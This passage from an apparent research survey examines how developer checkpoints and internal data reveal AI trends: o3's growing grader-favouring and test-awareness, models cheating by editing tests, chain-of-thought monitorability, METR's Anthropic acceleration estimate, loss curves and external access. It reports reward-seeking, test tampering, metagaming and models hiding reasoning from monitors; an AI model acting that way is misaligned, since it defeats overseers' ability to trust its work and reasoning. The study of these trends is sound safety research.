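Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in Log Falsification. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so random variation between attempts can't explain so large a change. However, each of the four percentages comes from a different fine-tuned copy, and testing the same copies on a second task doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the fine-tuning.

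A simpler measurement would not have shown the trend, because the two o3 checkpoints behaved almost the same by that measure. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, they mentioned a grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts, and their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%.

Later checkpoints might also have sided with the grader more because they learned the documents better. The comparisons without the grader can't rule this out on their own, because a model that favors neither users nor the leadership won't start to favor one just by learning both sets of preferences better. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with longer reasoning, and concluded that neither adequately explained the rise.

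They also tested the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests, it failed only for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that version and to gpt-oss-120b's existing preference for the grader.

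Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to produce two models that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

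These experiments show that outsiders can use the method, and can find reward-seeking, without a frontier developer's help. But outsiders could not have used those models to find that the tendency grew during a company's ordinary capability training. Redwood's runs rewarded solutions that passed the tests even when the model had tampered with the tests, so the runs provide little evidence about how often the tendency develops when a developer is trying to prevent cheating. All 144 copies descend from the same run, so they count as only one run's worth of evidence about ordinary training, a limitation that Højmark and colleagues acknowledge.

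The closest public substitute would be OLMo 3. Researchers could fine-tune its reinforcement-learning checkpoints on similar documents and see whether the gap grows. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the measurement worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could just mean the method needs more adjustment.

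### Pretraining and unwritten reasoning

Both o3 studies concern reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has also studied how pretraining affects oversight. A developer can watch for dangerous plans by reading a model's chain of thought, but only if the model has to write its plans down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examined how well such monitoring works as developers increase reasoning time, reinforcement learning and pretraining. A team led by Jeffrey Wang returned to the question in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026).

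Wang's team used two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that is better at this could also plan more harm without leaving a record. The second is how well a model can control what its chain of thought shows, which would help it hide a plan from a monitor.

Models whose base versions had lower perplexity (predicted text better) were better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The team calls both measures imperfect but expects monitoring to become harder as developers build more capable models.

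The pretraining result must come from more than one training run, because a single finished base model has only one perplexity. This is an advantage over the o3 studies. But if the base models come from successive generations, changes in the training recipe could explain part of the relationship. A size sweep with identical post-training would avoid this problem.

Outsiders can look for the same relationship in public models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that perplexity in base models correlates strongly with what their fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning. Researchers can calculate the perplexity of any open-weight base model, as Ivanov did in his study, and then test the fine-tuned version. For closed models, they depend on the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity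 scores, which also bear on trends in capability. draganover asks every frontier company to publish the relationship between perplexity and the length of the tasks its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

A relationship measured on open models may also not hold for models with a different architecture. The post cites a report that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. Such a model could do more unwritten reasoning than one would predict from its perplexity. Only someone who knew both the perplexity and the architecture could separate their effects.

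The evidence on reinforcement learning is less settled. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that further post-training reduced a model's control over its chain of thought, whereas Wang's team later found that reinforcement learning could increase it. The effect may depend on the tasks, the amount of training or how much model-written text the developer used beforehand. Researchers could test this with checkpoints from several reinforcement-learning runs on the same base model.

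Testers outside the companies have seen a similar decline in finished models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make monitoring possible across UK AISI's tests of unreleased frontier models. Many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This evidence makes a decline across product generations more credible, but tests of finished models alone cannot show how much of the decline comes from better pretraining. OpenAI's internal comparisons are more useful for that.

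### Predicting which traits training will spread

If researchers understood why reinforcement learning makes a trait more common, they would not need to discover each change after it happened. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team reports confirming the framework in experiments on several models and training set-ups. One prediction is that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

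A much simpler calculation, separate from Apollo's framework, shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a run contains enough training to make a strategy about 400 times as common relative to unrewarded behaviour, provided that it earns reward throughout. Each environment has its own shortcut, such as memorising the usual form of the answer, which earns reward only there. Reward-seeking earns the same reward in every environment, but the shortcuts start out 100 times as common. If the developer divides the run equally among N environments, reward-seeking grows relative to each shortcut by a factor of

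400^(1 − 1/N)

With one environment, both strategies grow equally and the shortcut stays 100 times as common as reward-seeking. With two, reward-seeking grows 20 times as much as each shortcut, so each shortcut is still five times as common. With five, it grows about 120 times as much and becomes more common than any of the shortcuts. All three cases use the same amount of training. The calculation assumes that what a model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not be true of real models.

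*Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which a sufficiently varied set of environments could make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even when it started out very rare. These results are a reason to expect the pattern in o3, but a single run with one mixture of environments isn't enough to test whether variety caused it.

A direct test would need several training runs from the same base model, with equal compute but different numbers of environments. Researchers would use the same test at successive checkpoints to measure how often the trait appeared. Anyone with enough computing power can try this on a small open model. The results would be more relevant to frontier systems if a developer repeated the experiment with its own environments, many of which it keeps private.

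A cheaper test could use the records of one existing run. For each environment, a developer would count the attempts that showed the trait and compare their average reward with the other attempts' average. Researchers could use those figures to predict how common the trait should be at the next checkpoint, then measure how common it is. Developers already record attempts and rewards during reinforcement learning, so the main extra work would be identifying the trait in each attempt. Outsiders can't reconstruct this information from the finished model, or even from the checkpoints alone.

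### How developers choose which runs to study

A developer that shares private checkpoints usually chooses which training run they come from, and that choice can bias the findings. OpenAI and Apollo looked through o3's training history because they had already seen the finished model talk about being tested. That made this run more likely than an average one to show an increase in such talk. Højmark and colleagues then used checkpoints from the same run, so their study adds a second kind of measurement but not a second independent case of ordinary training.

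Such a choice can have a large effect. Suppose a company has ten training runs in which the change in some behaviour averages zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest increase will typically be about 4.6 points. Researchers who see only the run with that increase will think that training tends to make the behaviour more common. If the company shares only its most reassuring run, they will see a fall of about the same size.

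How a developer selected a training run matters less when the claim is only that something can happen. The increase in o3 from 2% to 20.6% shows that a model can come to reason about alignment tests far more often without training on any such tests, regardless of how OpenAI picked the run. To say how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many runs OpenAI could have examined and what happened in the others.

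Even within one run, the developer decides which part outsiders can study. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined only a portion of o3's capability training, and a trend in that portion might reverse later in the run. The developer also controls when studies are published. The metagaming study appeared 11 months after o3's release, and the reward-seeking study appeared after 15 months. By then OpenAI had released newer models, for which it published no comparable checkpoint results.

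Companies may also be reluctant to share a run that makes them look bad. OpenAI has published several unflattering results about o3, but outsiders can't tell what it has not published. A developer could reduce the problem by listing all its training runs above a certain size and letting an outside group choose among them before anyone measures the behaviour. Both would also have to agree to publish the result whatever it was. Embedded assessors, like those in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, would be well placed to check that the list was complete.

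### Whether outsiders can repeat the findings

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the o3 measurements on the original checkpoints without the company's help. Public accounts also describe those checkpoints inconsistently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the checkpoints were part of o3's training. In a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from Apollo instead calls them early and late checkpoints of a larger run "from a bigger model", so the size of the model is also in doubt.

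Outsiders can do some checking with published transcripts. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* re-examines the transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya released and questions whether they really show metagaming. Such criticism is useful because the reported rates depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as metagaming. However, outsiders would need a random sample of transcripts, rather than a few chosen examples, to estimate how often that judgement was wrong.

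Developers can also publish their tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's earlier monitoring study, along with code for its main measure, so researchers can run the same tests on other models and compare the results. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* shares a small test in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during capability training. Anyone can look for the same shift in an open training run, though a different result there would not show that the original was wrong.

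Repeating the training is harder. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* reported that training for traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour on a wide range of alignment tests. OpenAI did not publish the details of its environments or data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own versions and trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, for 100 steps, or about 51,000 attempts. They reproduced the main results on that model but got much weaker ones on two models from other families.

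Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for the other models, which also had less room to improve. The method may also work better on OpenAI's models. They can't tell these explanations apart without OpenAI's environments or a test of their own data on OpenAI's larger models. They released their code, data and checkpoints, so other researchers can at least investigate the weaker results.

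If a developer keeps its checkpoints, it can rerun an outsider's test on them years later without repeating the original training run, which gives checkpoint studies an advantage over studies that require new training. Højmark and colleagues' method would take more work because each new belief requires further fine-tuning, but OpenAI could do that fine-tuning itself.

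## Capability trends estimated from developers' internal data

Developers can also share measurements without sharing the models. Three disclosures in November and December 2026 did this. METR published a growth estimate based partly on the scores of unreleased Anthropic models, and OpenAI and Anthropic then each published the pretraining loss of their successive models. All three concern capability, and none measures alignment properties such as deception or reward-seeking. They also track models by date instead of training compute, so they describe trends across model generations, not model sizes. They are still useful real examples of how much internal data can change a trend estimated from public models.

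### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR had scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

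The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the index rose in two periods:

acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

A model that Anthropic never released has no launch date, so METR used the day it became available to most employees.

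| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making roughly two years' worth of its former progress in one year. METR's overall judgement was also "around twice" the earlier rate, but it said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

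The 95% interval allows for scatter in the scores but not for uncertainty about how to analyse them. The other analyses gave estimates as low as 1.1, well below the interval. Scores from more unreleased models would narrow the interval without showing which analysis was right. The benchmarks are also a growing problem, because Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of them.

### What the unreleased models added

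Internal data raised the estimate only slightly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that an earlier Anthropic system card put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that data from recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Both figures are well inside METR's interval.

The unreleased models were more useful for showing what kind of change had happened. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then kept rising at the old rate. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

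A few extra models can help distinguish faster growth from a one-time jump. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year, and a model released six months after some change scores 14.5 points more than the last model before it. The growth rate may have nearly doubled, to 29 points a year, or the score may have jumped by 7 points and then risen by 7.5 at the old rate. One model can't distinguish these explanations. A second model six months later, which the developer has before the public does, should be 29 points above the starting level if growth has nearly doubled, but only 22 if there was a single jump.

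The internal scores could reflect both a jump and faster growth. In November, dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. This acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate.

The number of separate models is also uncertain. METR's chart labels two unreleased models "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", and each has the same date as a public model. dprkay infers that the two models in each pair are different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

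If dprkay is right, the two models in each pair share whatever was unusual about their pretraining. Treating their scores as independent would make the interval too narrow, as it would with checkpoints from a single run. Two such pairs probably have a modest effect, and Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating which models share a base model, without publishing anything about how it trained them.

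### Why pooling lowered the estimate

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster. If so, 1.9 is an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Adding the other companies' models would then distort the comparison, and 1.9 could be more accurate for Anthropic.

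Further testing could help separate these explanations. Anthropic could rerun its older models on a wider range of benchmarks to see whether the index had underrated them. METR could compare developers on private questions that none of them could have prepared for. The first test would require old models that Anthropic may no longer offer to customers, which is another reason for developers to keep their checkpoints.

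Companies may also speed up at different times, which a pooled trend can hide. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by analyzing the public version of the index. The analysis found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate showed no similar change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. The data are sparse, but Anthropic's change is visible in public scores alone.

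Many readers attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the same speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning that OpenAI had a year earlier. Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change, so at least one doubling of this kind happened without them.

METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the 80% figure tentative. An index of benchmark scores can show that progress became faster, but not whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

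### The redactions

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that might establish the cause. It opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and research bottlenecks.

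METR was able to publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check how METR weighed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, and so could not check those reasons either.

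The full evidence might not have produced agreement. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's considerably uncertain. Anthropic also limited access by withdrawing a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

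Internal data made one of Anthropic's public statements more precise. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

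The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The published index can't establish whether the rate of progress has doubled, because an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two. METR's assessment provides strong evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, weaker evidence that its rate doubled, and very little that outsiders can check about how much of the change came from AI.

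### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, OpenAI published one internal measurement for a long series of models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki wrote that publishing the measurement gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

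To calculate the loss, a developer gives a base model some text that it did not train on and records the probability the model assigns to each correct next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest of the calculation, which takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

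N is the number of tokens in the text. A lower value means better prediction. Reversing the calculation gives the geometric mean probability of the correct token, which is easier to picture. The loss values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
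| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

These differences look small for such large changes in ability. Researchers have also worked out the relationship between loss and ability after the fact. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore much less certain than the measurements.

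OpenAI gave loss values for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight line segments to these values. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded one additional OpenAI model, which was unreleased.

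By those slopes, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the previous three years. That difference is too large to be a small fluctuation in the data. But the ratio of the slopes is too uncertain to report as precisely as 7.1. The fit estimates four parameters (the height of the line, two slopes and the date of the break) from thirteen models, and the second segment covers less than a year.

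### Acceleration or the timing of training runs

The sharp break could come from the timing of large pretraining runs, even if the underlying methods improved steadily. A company may go years without training a new flagship model with its best pretraining methods and much more compute. Loss would then improve little from release to release until the next big run, when several years of progress would appear at once.

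Suppose OpenAI could have lowered its loss by 0.04 every year from 2023 but made full use of that progress only in 2026:

| Start of year | Loss the company could have reached | Loss of its newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2024 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2025 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 2026 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 2027 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In this invented example, the newest model's loss falls by 0.16 during 2026, almost exactly the rate that METR's analysis found, although the company's methods never improved faster than 0.04 a year. Someone who sees only the releases therefore can't distinguish a burst of progress from earlier progress that was released late.

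Several features of OpenAI's data fit this explanation. Mowshowitz, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses, so OpenAI could already train a model with roughly GPT-5.5's loss in early 2025, more than a year before it released GPT-5.5.

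The earliest values support the same conclusion. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, loss fell by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the slow rate METR's analysis found. OpenAI's pretraining therefore seems to have improved quickly, then hardly at all in its main products, and then quickly again. A fit with only two segments has to average the first two periods.

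However, timing may not be the whole explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model. OpenAI says another large wave of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. The next few models should help show which explanation is right. A model's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the recent rate, but in about 21 months at the steady rate in the invented example.

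The measurement may also have exaggerated the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published values may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would cover more text and be harder to predict. A newer model with an unchanged loss of 0.91 per token would have a loss of about 0.86 on the old scale. The apparently flat period would then have included about two years of progress at METR's slow rate.

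OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out code set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. A change in training data could affect the curve too. Raschka says developers adjust the proportion of code in the training mix, and a model that trains on more code will usually predict code better, even if it improves less at everything else. Results on a second kind of text, such as scientific papers, would help to test this explanation.

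Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also discuss what additional data would help to interpret the acceleration. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the losses fell along one smooth curve, larger training runs would explain the acceleration. If recent models were well below the older models' curve, improved methods or data would have to explain some of it. OpenAI could publish this chart with compute shown relative to GPT-4's. The date on which each base model finished pretraining would test the timing explanation directly, because several products released months apart may have started from the same base model.

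### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, within two weeks of Pachocki's article, Anthropic published its own pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was responding in kind. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had cited the risk of helping competitors as its reason for redacting METR's report. Its reply to Pachocki suggests that a company may be more willing to publish a measurement once a competitor has done so.

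Loss has fallen over time at both companies. But a reader can't place the two curves on one chart and see which company is ahead, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer and the test text as well as the model. The effect of the tokenizer is easy to calculate if both models read the same text:

loss per character = loss per token / average characters per token

Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average 3.2 characters, so its loss per character is 0.25. Another company's model has a higher loss per token, 0.90, but its tokens average 4 characters, so its loss per character is 0.225 and it is the better predictor.

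Such a conversion can't correct for different test texts. Code is more repetitive than ordinary prose, so the same model can have a much lower loss on it. Collections of code also differ, and OpenAI tested on code from its own codebase, which other companies presumably can't use. A fair comparison would need a common text that no developer had trained on, with results reported per character or per byte. An independent group could hold the text and give it to each company only for the test.

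Each company's curve can still show whether its pretraining is speeding up, provided the company keeps its method fixed. Mowshowitz argues that it would be fine at first if the numbers weren't comparable between companies, because the trend across one company's models matters most. Pachocki's larger proposal, however, would require comparable numbers. Companies would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. A common loss limit of 0.70 would mean different things at companies with different tokenizers.

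### Progress that loss does not measure

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss describes the base model, so it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Two products built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss even if one received a hundred times as much reinforcement learning.

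Pretraining loss can suggest a slowdown while a developer's models are improving quickly. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but its rate of progress on the public capability index roughly doubled in 2024. Pretraining loss also leaves out the extra reasoning a model does while working on a task. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI has said chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

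Ivanov's analysis of open-weight models likewise found that about half of their recent progress happened with base model quality held fixed. That half is especially important for safety research because the changes in o3's reasoning about tests and its growing tendency to side with its grader both appeared during reinforcement learning. A company could publish an accurate loss curve that showed neither change. Still, a sharp fall in loss is a reason to test whether monitoring still works, because Wang's team found a link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

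### What a size sweep would have settled

All of these curves reflect both larger training runs and improved recipes, and a size sweep could separate the two effects. Suppose a company's old flagship used 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and had a loss of 0.90, while its new one used 10²⁶ and has a loss of 0.78. In the company's sweep of models trained with the old recipe, loss fell by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, the old recipe would have reached 0.85 with the new flagship's compute.

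| Source of the improvement | Fall in loss |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, old recipe | 0.05 |
| New recipe, same compute | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.12 |

By the same trend, the company would have needed about 25 times more compute to get the second improvement without changing its recipe. Real loss curves flatten as models grow, so the true figure would probably be higher. A company could publish the two contributions without revealing the recipe or the absolute amount of compute.

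OpenAI could test the timing explanation by training a small model with each of its main recipes from 2023 to 2026, using the same compute and tokenizer for each. If loss fell steadily from one recipe to the next, OpenAI's methods had been improving throughout, and it had been late to use them in its flagship models. A sudden fall in 2026 would mean that the methods had started to improve faster. If all the small models had nearly the same loss, most of the break would probably have come from larger training runs.

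OpenAI would need to train some of these models more than once. Choshen and colleagues reported that runs with different random seeds can differ in loss by up to about 3.5%. At a loss of 0.9, that is a difference of about 0.03, which is more than a year's improvement at the slow rate in METR's analysis. Many runs would differ by much less. As is usual with small models, a recipe's advantage may also shrink or grow at the flagship's size. Training each recipe at two sizes would give some warning of this.

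Anthropic could investigate the acceleration in its capability index by separately applying its post-training methods from October 2025 and October 2026 to the same strong base model, with equal compute. A large difference in scores would support nostalgebraist's suggestion that reinforcement learning drove much of the acceleration. If the difference was small, pretraining would be the more likely source. Pretraining a set of small models would not be enough, because the index measures finished models and small ones may fail the hardest tasks however they are trained.

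Neither experiment would show how much of the improvement came from AI assistance, since a recipe has the same effect on a model whether or not AI helped design it. METR would still need evidence about the research process, such as how long similar projects took with and without AI agents. A sweep could show how much the recipes had improved, so less of the argument would depend on evidence that Anthropic is unwilling to publish.

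The same models could also provide alignment data with little extra work. Anthropic already runs capability benchmarks on models it never releases, and it could give each one a fixed test for whether it falsely reports completing tasks. If the models differed only in date, the results would show another trend across generations, with more data points than public releases provide. To measure how size affects honesty, Anthropic would have to give the same post-training to base models of different sizes.

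## How outside researchers have been given access so far

Developers have mostly given outsiders access to unreleased models so they could check a single product for dangers shortly before its launch. Over time, testers have also gained access to earlier versions and some training records. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators roughly the access their own employees have. OpenAI's first agreements, announced in November, fall well short of that promise, but they include checkpoints, which makes them unusually relevant to research on trends.

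### Tests before a launch

In early 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also let some researchers use GPT-4's base model and gave a few groups early access to fine-tuning. In November 2023, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues used the fine-tuning access to show that 340 training examples were enough to remove most of GPT-4's refusals. Researchers could therefore compare differently trained versions of GPT-4, but they could not compare GPT-4 with smaller models trained the same way.

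METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve assessments made in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and September 2026. METR also made three assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, which was possible because both publish their weights. METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. But OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor regardless of the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

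In 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 red teamers (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work, which they tested from early March to late June. Access to several checkpoints over a period of months was close to what Shevlane had asked for two years earlier. But to measure a trend, the red teamers would have had to run the same test on every snapshot, and red teamers usually try new approaches as they go.

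In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports that it continued to share early versions of later models, giving outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the versions it was considering for launch. For GPT-5, it also provided versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own test results. Groups working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safety mitigations, and several other groups could read its chain of thought. Biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only version and judged how much its advice would help a novice.

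Testing one model with and without its safeguards shows how much behavior the safeguards hide at that size. If OpenAI provided both versions at three or four sizes, researchers could see whether the amount of hidden behavior grows with scale, which matters more for predicting the next model.

OpenAI has also asked outsiders to review an experiment that it ran itself. Before releasing gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few groups outside the large companies have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI gave reviewers its methods and transcripts over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions.

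A developer could handle a size sweep the same way. It would train and test the models itself, and outsiders would approve the tests beforehand and read the transcripts afterwards. The outsiders would have to trust the developer to include every model, but no weights or checkpoints would leave the developer's control.

Outside testers still get little time for ordinary launch tests. In September 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. When Apollo tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors but remarked more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. A few checkpoints could have shown whether good behaviour and awareness of testing rose together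 during training, which testers can't learn from a finished model however long they have it.

### What launch testers could publish

OpenAI's 2025 post includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of "Non-Public Models", defined as models, versions and snapshots that the public could not yet use on the proposed publication date.

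Under that definition, a finished model's outputs stop being confidential once OpenAI releases the model, although the company still reviews the paper. OpenAI usually doesn't release checkpoints, so results from them stay confidential unless the company agrees to publish them. Another extract ends confidentiality after two years for anything that is not a trade secret. Under such terms, a researcher could measure a trend during training but be free to report only the result from the finished model.

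OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical reports have passed that review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. OpenAI has also sometimes agreed to publish results from versions it never released, as in the two studies of o3's private checkpoints described earlier. But both studies were joint projects with OpenAI researchers, so they don't show what an independent group could publish.

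METR negotiated somewhat broader terms with several companies in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant provided its most capable internal model with the full chain of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

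METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independently of any product launch. If METR keeps some tests unchanged, later rounds could show a trend across model generations that includes each company's best internal models. The companies would still change their training recipes between rounds, so METR could not attribute the trend to model size.

### Government institutes

The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both.

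A government institute has an advantage over most independent testers because it sees successive models from several companies. UK AISI could compare unreleased models across companies and generations, and it found that models were becoming harder to monitor. But each company supplied the model it was about to launch, without smaller versions trained with the same recipe.

### What the European code requires

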